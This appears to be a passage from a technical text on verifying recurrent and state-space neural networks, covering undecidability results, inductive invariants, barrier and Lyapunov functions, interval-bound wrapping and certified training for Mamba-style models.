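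A single neuron stores a whole stack as a number q between 0 and 1, written in base 4. The digit 1 stands for the symbol 0, the digit 3 stands for the symbol 1, and an empty stack is 0. A stack with 1 on top and 0 below it is therefore 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. The operations are simple formulas:

| Operation | Formula | Result for q = 13/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top symbol | σ(4q − 2) | 1 |
| Remove a 1 from the top | 4q − 3 | 1/4, a stack with only a 0 |
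| Put a 0 on top | q/4 + 1/4 | 29/64 |
| Test whether anything is left | σ(4q) | 1 |

Base 4 leaves gaps between the codes. Stacks with 0 on top have codes from 1/4 up to 1/2, and stacks with 1 on top have codes from 3/4 up to 1. A continuous function can therefore be 0 on one range and 1 on the other. In ordinary binary, the two ranges would touch at 1/2, and no continuous function could separate them.

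The machine also has to remove a symbol in some states and leave the stack alone in others. This seems to require multiplying q by a control signal c that is 0 or 1, which a ReLU network cannot do. Siegelmann and Sontag use the cut-off instead. If s is the top symbol, the new stack is

σ(4q − 2s + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c).

When c = 1, the second term is 0 and the first is 4q − 2s − 1, which removes the symbol. When c = 0, the first term is 0 and the second is q, so nothing changes.

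A network with 1,058 neurons of this type can run every program. It is therefore undecidable whether a given neuron ever takes the value 0, since that value could signal that the program has halted. The construction needs exact numbers because each symbol added to a stack takes up two more binary digits. A network that stores its values in a fixed number of bits has finitely many states and must eventually repeat one, so the question becomes decidable in principle.

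### How small an undecidable system can be

Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon (1994), in *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems*, proved that repeatedly applying piecewise-linear maps of the plane can carry out any computation, so two numbers are enough to store the state. Koiran (1992), in *On the relations between dynamical systems and boolean circuits*, works with continuous maps of this type, all of which ReLU networks can compute. Verification with no limit on the number of steps is therefore undecidable even for ReLU networks with two inputs and two outputs.

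*On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) states that, in one dimension, the problem of deciding whether one given number ever leads to another is open even for maps with two pieces. For maps with a single piece, a polynomial-time algorithm exists in any dimension, so the difficulty comes from switching between pieces. *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (2023) settles the two-piece case for maps that never send two inputs to the same output, which excludes the two-piece tent map.

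The tent map itself is easy because its slopes are whole numbers. Starting from 3/11, every later value is also a multiple of 1/11 between 0 and 1. There are only twelve such numbers, so the sequence must soon repeat, and we can list every value it reaches. With a slope of 3/2, the denominators could double at every step, and this argument would fail.

The question can become decidable when it is restricted. With a single starting point and a limit on the number of steps, we can run the map, and *On the complexity of bounded time and precision reachability for piecewise affine* (2016) shows that this problem is among the hardest solvable in polynomial time. *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows that the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete for robust systems, roughly those in which tiny disturbances don't change what the system can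 reach.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that verification is also undecidable for temporal logic formulas in which "always" or "at some point" has no time limit. Their proof uses an environment that only copies the agent's action into the next state, so the recurrent network effectively runs on its own. Even then, it is undecidable whether one coordinate of the action ever exceeds a given constant.

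They also point out an error in an earlier proof for agents without memory. That proof tried to build a step function out of ReLUs, which is impossible because a step function is discontinuous and any combination of continuous functions is continuous. Koiran's two-dimensional maps don't need a discontinuity. If the environment stores the two numbers and the agent computes the map, the problem is undecidable for agents without memory too.

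### Texts of any length

State-space models such as Mamba are an alternative to transformers for processing text. They process one token at a time and update a state of fixed size, so the number of steps is the length of the text. In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) ask whether a given model accepts at least one text. This covers safety questions such as whether the model ever accepts a text containing a forbidden symbol.

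Whether a state-space model accepts any text is undecidable when the text can be of any length. The proof uses a Minsky machine, a program with two counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero. Such machines are as powerful as Turing machines, so no algorithm can decide in general whether they halt. The text can contain a complete record of the program's run, so the model only has to check it. One layer adds up the steps to compute the counters, and the rest of the model checks that each step follows the rules. The model therefore accepts some text exactly when the program halts.

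The table gives their results for diagonal models, the class that includes Mamba, in which each coordinate of the state has its own multiplier.

| Restriction | Complexity |
|---|---|
| None | Undecidable |
| Number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text's length | Undecidable |
| At most n tokens, with n written as n marks | NP-complete |
| At most n tokens, with n written in binary | PSPACE-hard, and in NEXPTIME |
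| Fixed number of bits per value | PSPACE-complete |

The notation for n matters because complexity theory measures time against the length of the problem's description. In binary, a limit of a million tokens takes only 20 digits to write, so a text within the limit can be exponentially longer than the description.

The last row describes real computers. If a model with b bits per value accepts at least one text, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in b and the size of the model. An algorithm could therefore check every text up to that length, but there are far too many for a practical verifier.

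### One query for infinitely many steps

A sound method can still prove many individual properties. The most important tool is the inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and for which a step from any state in the set leads to another state in the set. If every state in the set is safe, the system stays safe forever.

For the tent map, the range from 0 to 1 is an inductive invariant. To verify this, the solver searches for an x with 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and either f(x) < 0 or f(x) > 1. This query contains one copy of the network. It is unsatisfiable, which proves that the value never exceeds 1, no matter how many steps are taken.

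The set of safe states is often not itself an invariant. For example, the sequence starting at 2/7 never exceeds 6/7, because it repeats the cycle found earlier, 2/7 → 4/7 → 6/7 → 2/7. But the range of safe states, from 0 to 6/7, is not inductive, because it contains 1/2, which the map sends to 1. The solver would return 1/2 as a counterexample, although the sequence from 2/7 never visits it.

Induction over several steps, called k-induction, can sometimes repair such a proof. The solver assumes that k consecutive states are safe and tries to prove that the next one is. It also checks the first k states directly. Here this fails for every k, because the k states

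1/2^k, ..., 1/8, 1/4, 1/2

are all safe and the next state is 1. Many tools also require the k states to differ from each other, but these already do.

A lasso, which is a sequence that returns to an earlier state and then repeats, proves the claim. The sequence from 2/7 returns to its start after three steps, so it never leaves the set {2/7, 4/7, 6/7}. This set is an inductive invariant, and all three numbers are at most 6/7.

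The proof covers only the exact start 2/7. The map doubles the length of any interval that doesn't have 1/2 inside it. An interval cannot keep doubling within the range from 0 to 1, so it eventually contains 1/2, and the next step reaches 1. The claim is therefore false for every interval of starts around 2/7, however narrow. It is also false for the 64-bit program described earlier, which ends at 0. The only nonzero number that the map sends to 0 is 1, so the program must reach 1, which exceeds 6/7, before it reaches 0.

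Undecidability also implies that some true properties have no invariant that linear inequalities can describe, so no solver, however good, can find one. If every true property had such an invariant, we could settle any safety property with one rational starting state by running two searches in parallel. The first would run the network step by step to look for a violation. The second would go through every possible list of linear inequalities, using a solver to check whether each list describes a safe invariant. One of the two searches would always succeed, which would make the problem decidable.

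### Searching for invariants

Hosseini and colleagues look for invariants in two ways. The first starts with the initial states and keeps adding the states reachable in one more step until nothing new appears. For the tent map with initial states from 0 to 0.1, the upper end of the set grows to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and finally 1. The second starts with all possible states and applies the system repeatedly to see whether the set shrinks until it contains only safe states. For the tent map, the set never shrinks, because the map sends the range from 0 to 1 onto itself.

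The test case was a simulated pole on a cart, starting upright in the centre. The property requires the pole's angle and the cart's position to stay within given limits forever. A controller with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons satisfied it, and each run took between 5 and 12 seconds. A controller with one layer of 16 failed for every angle limit, and showing this took two or three seconds. With one layer of 32, the fastest run took 41 seconds and at least one timed out after 10,000 seconds.

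By contrast, the 500-step cart-pole property in the 2026 closed-loop competition remains unproved. The two results are not directly comparable, because Hosseini and colleagues used different controllers and a piecewise-linear approximation of the physics. But they show that proving a property for an unlimited number of steps can take less computation than proving it for a large fixed number, since the computation needed depends on how soon the search finds an invariant.

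The second experiment tested whether a pendulum eventually swings close to upright. Finding a number of steps within which every path gets there proves that it does, and finding a path that never gets there, such as a lasso, refutes it. The search went up to 20 steps and took much longer than for the cart. Checking a controller with 20 recurrent neurons took between 36 minutes and almost two hours per property, and checking one with two layers of ten timed out on three of the four properties.

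The lasso search as printed is flawed because it reports a lasso whenever the set of states after t steps overlaps an earlier set. For example, if a system adds 1/2 at every step and can start anywhere from 0 to 1, its states after one step range from 0.5 to 1.5. This overlaps the starting range, but no path ever returns to an earlier state. The search should report a lasso only if a single path visits the same state twice. A mixed-integer program can express this condition, but the pendulum refutations are reliable only if the implementation imposed it.

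### Bounds that change with time

The invariant method of Jacoby and colleagues lets the bounds depend on the step number. Their example is the single recurrent neuron described earlier, whose output is ReLU(input + memory). If every input lies between −3 and 3, the output can grow by at most 3 at each step, starting from 0, so the memory at step t is at most 3(t − 1).

To verify this bound, they turn the memory m and the step number t into ordinary inputs. The query asks for values with

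−3 ≤ x ≤ 3, t ≥ 1, m ≤ 3(t − 1) and ReLU(x + m) > 3t.

The first query is unsatisfiable, so if the bound holds at one step, it also holds at the next. A second query uses the bound to prove the actual property, for example that the output stays below 16 for the first five steps. Each query contains one copy of the network and one extra input, regardless of the number of steps.

The method still needs a limit on the number of steps. At step 6, the bound allows an output of 18, and six inputs of 3 produce it. A single bound for all steps must not depend on t. If the neuron used only half of its memory at each step, m ≤ 6 would be such a bound, because 3 + 6/2 = 6.

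The tool finds the bounds automatically but considers only bounds that are linear in t. For layers with several memory units, a mixed-integer program chooses all the slopes together, with a constraint for every step up to the horizon. On 2,850 robustness queries about six speaker-recognition networks, with horizons from 2 to 20 steps, the tool proved 1,919 (67 per cent) and was inconclusive on the rest. It proved fewer properties at longer horizons because the linear bounds kept rising while the neurons' actual values mostly levelled off.

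### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A barrier function describes an invariant by a formula instead of a list of inequalities. It assigns a number B(x) to every state x and must satisfy three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B ≤ 0 at the next state too.

The states with B(x) ≤ 0 then form an inductive invariant. For the tent map, B(x) = |x − 1/2| − 1/2 is a barrier function that shows the value stays between 0 and 1. Two ReLUs can compute |x − 1/2|, so B is a small network. In larger systems, developers train a network to serve as B and use a verifier to check the conditions.

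A Lyapunov function V proves stability, meaning that the system settles at a chosen state. V is 0 at that state, and at every other state it is positive and decreases with the next step. The earlier controller multiplies its state by 0.9 at each call, so V(x) = |x| decreases by 0.1·|x| per step and the state approaches 0. The tent map has no Lyapunov function for the state 0, because it doubles small values.

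One query can check the main condition if a single network contains everything involved. Its input is the state x. Inside, the controller chooses an action, a model of the physics computes the next state x′, and two copies of V evaluate x and x′. The outputs are V(x), V(x′) − V(x) and x′. The query then asks for an x in the region of interest with V(x) ≤ c and

either V(x′) − V(x) ≥ 0 or x′ outside the region.

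If the query is unsatisfiable, V decreases at every step and no trajectory that starts in the region V(x) ≤ c can leave that region. The competition's LSNC-ReLU benchmark includes stability queries of this kind for a quadrotor.

V is already 0 at the chosen state and cannot decrease there, so the query must exclude a small area around it. In the example, if states within 0.01 of 0 are excluded, V decreases by at least 0.001 per step everywhere else, so a state that starts between −1 and 1 enters the excluded area within 990 steps. This proves that the state gets close to 0, but what happens inside the area needs a separate argument.

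No method can prove stability for every stable system. According to *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026), stability from every starting state is undecidable for continuous piecewise-linear maps in three dimensions, and two dimensions are enough if the map may be discontinuous. The paper extends the result to a common type of controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step.

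### The wrapping effect

Interval bounds are the fastest way to follow a system over time, and if they stop growing, they form an inductive invariant. But on some stable systems they grow forever. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studies which sequence models have this problem.

One cause of growing error is the wrapping effect. A verifier that uses intervals stores a box with sides parallel to the axes. If a step rotates the box, the verifier must wrap the rotated box in a larger upright one, and the next step rotates that larger box. The error therefore compounds, even if each step also shrinks the box as it rotates it.

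Xie and Alanwar give an example with a state of two numbers, p and q. Each step computes

new p = 0.6p + 0.6q + x/2 and new q = −0.6p + 0.6q + x/2,

where x is a new input between −ε and ε. Without the input, a step rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks its distance from the origin by about 15 per cent. The state can therefore never be more than about 4.7ε from the origin.

The intervals don't reflect this. If p and q both lie between −r and r, the new interval for either one extends to 0.6r + 0.6r + ε/2 = 1.2r + ε/2. The sign of −0.6 makes no difference, because the interval calculation uses the worst case for each number separately. After t steps, the intervals extend to 2.5ε(1.2^t − 1) in both directions:

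| Steps | Interval bound | True distance from the origin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.7ε | At most 4.7ε |
| 10 | 13ε | At most 4.7ε |
| 20 | 93ε | At most 4.7ε |
| 50 | 22,700ε | At most 4.7ε |

Disks solve the problem in this example. A rotated disk is still a disk of the same size, so it doesn't have to be enclosed in a larger one, and its radius never exceeds 4.7ε. For layers that rotate each part of their state in a fixed way, Xie and Alanwar prove that a disk's radius is at most π/2 times as large as necessary.

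They also trained two models with such layers to classify film reviews and verified them with both shapes. With boxes, the computed effect of a tiny change was about 10^65 times too large even with no text before the review. With 1,024 tokens before it, the numbers overflowed on almost every review. With disks, the computed effect stayed about 5,000 to 6,000 times too large at every length of preceding text, and the method certified 89 per cent of the reviews for one model and 93.5 per cent for the other, even when that text was infinitely long.

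### Why boxes suit Mamba

In a Mamba layer, each coordinate h of the state follows its own rule,

new h = a·h + u,

where a is between 0 and 1. Both a and u depend on the current token and its neighbours but not on h. A larger old state therefore always gives a larger or equal new state, so the ends of the old interval determine the ends of the new one. There is no rotation and no mixing between coordinates. Given the ranges of a and u at each step, intervals lose nothing over time.

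The intervals also converge. If a is 0.9 and u lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the range from −1 to 1 is an inductive invariant, because 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 = 1. Xie and Alanwar extend this calculation to several layers and to a passage of text that repeats any number of times, with different small changes in each copy. The verifier processes the passage a fixed number of times and obtains a guarantee that holds for any number of repetitions.

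The ranges of a and u can still be very loose. In ordinarily trained models, interval bounds overestimated the effect of small changes by a factor of about 500 to 178,000. This factor hardly changed as the preceding text grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens, so the overestimate came from the network and not from the length of the text.

Intervals often fail on LSTM networks and gated recurrent units (GRUs), which compute their multipliers from the state itself and mix its coordinates with positive and negative weights. Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM with two neurons whose true range of states shrinks to zero width as the allowed change in its input approaches zero. For every nonzero change, however, the interval for its output, which can only lie between −1 and 1, grows to a width of at least 0.94.

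Trained networks behaved similarly. In a typical case, the network reduced small differences, but the interval calculation multiplied them by 1.2 to 2.3 at every token. When a changed token was 128 or more tokens before the end, intervals certified nothing. Zonotopes worked over several hundred tokens, and over more with more terms. CROWN still gave useful bounds at 64 tokens on every review tested, but each bound took almost three minutes. Xie and Alanwar leave open whether any set description of fixed size can follow these networks indefinitely.

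### The accuracy cost of a certificate for every length

Two kinds of guarantee are possible for an infinite text. One covers only the limit that the model approaches as a passage repeats forever, not any finite number of copies. The other covers every number of copies, including none. With changes of one part in 100 million, the first guarantee held for ordinarily trained models on 84 to 93.5 per cent of reviews, but the second held on at most 0.5 per cent. A user would want the second guarantee, which requires training the model for it.

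Certified training that computes bounds over finite texts can reduce its penalty by making a state coordinate change more slowly, which leaves the coordinate's long-run interval as wide as before. Mamba multiplies each new contribution to the state by roughly 1 − a, so a coordinate changes slowly when a is close to 1. Suppose a is 0.999 and each contribution, after this multiplication, lies between −0.001 and 0.001. After 100 tokens, the interval extends only to about 0.095, but in the long run it extends to 1.

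The remedy is to compute the penalty from the bounds for every length. Xie and Alanwar tried this on small two-layer models, with synonym substitutions as the allowed changes and a cap on how slowly a coordinate may change. They compared the results with standard certified training:

| Model | Change in accuracy | Result for every number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| minGRU, a simplified GRU without state-dependent gates | −0.3 points, to 83.7% | Guarantee on 72.2% of reviews, 2.8 points fewer than with no preceding text |
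| Mamba | −9.9 points on average | Kept 99% of the guarantees it had with no preceding text |

The Mamba figure is uncertain because it averages only three training runs, which differed widely. Two fell below 78 per cent accuracy. A milder penalty, based on the infinite limit alone, reduced Mamba's accuracy by 2.2 points and kept at least 80 per cent of its guarantees, but only for that limit.

The cap also limits memory. After 4,096 further words, the capped models retained no detectable trace of the review. On a separate memory task, only a cap of 2,048 tokens, twice the span the models had to remember, preserved both the guarantees and most of the memory.

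Guarantees for arbitrary texts are much weaker. The method certified 85.5 per cent of reviews for Mamba and 75.7 per cent for minGRU when the preceding text was a single neutral token repeated any number of times. It certified none when the preceding text could be any sequence drawn from a set of eight tokens.
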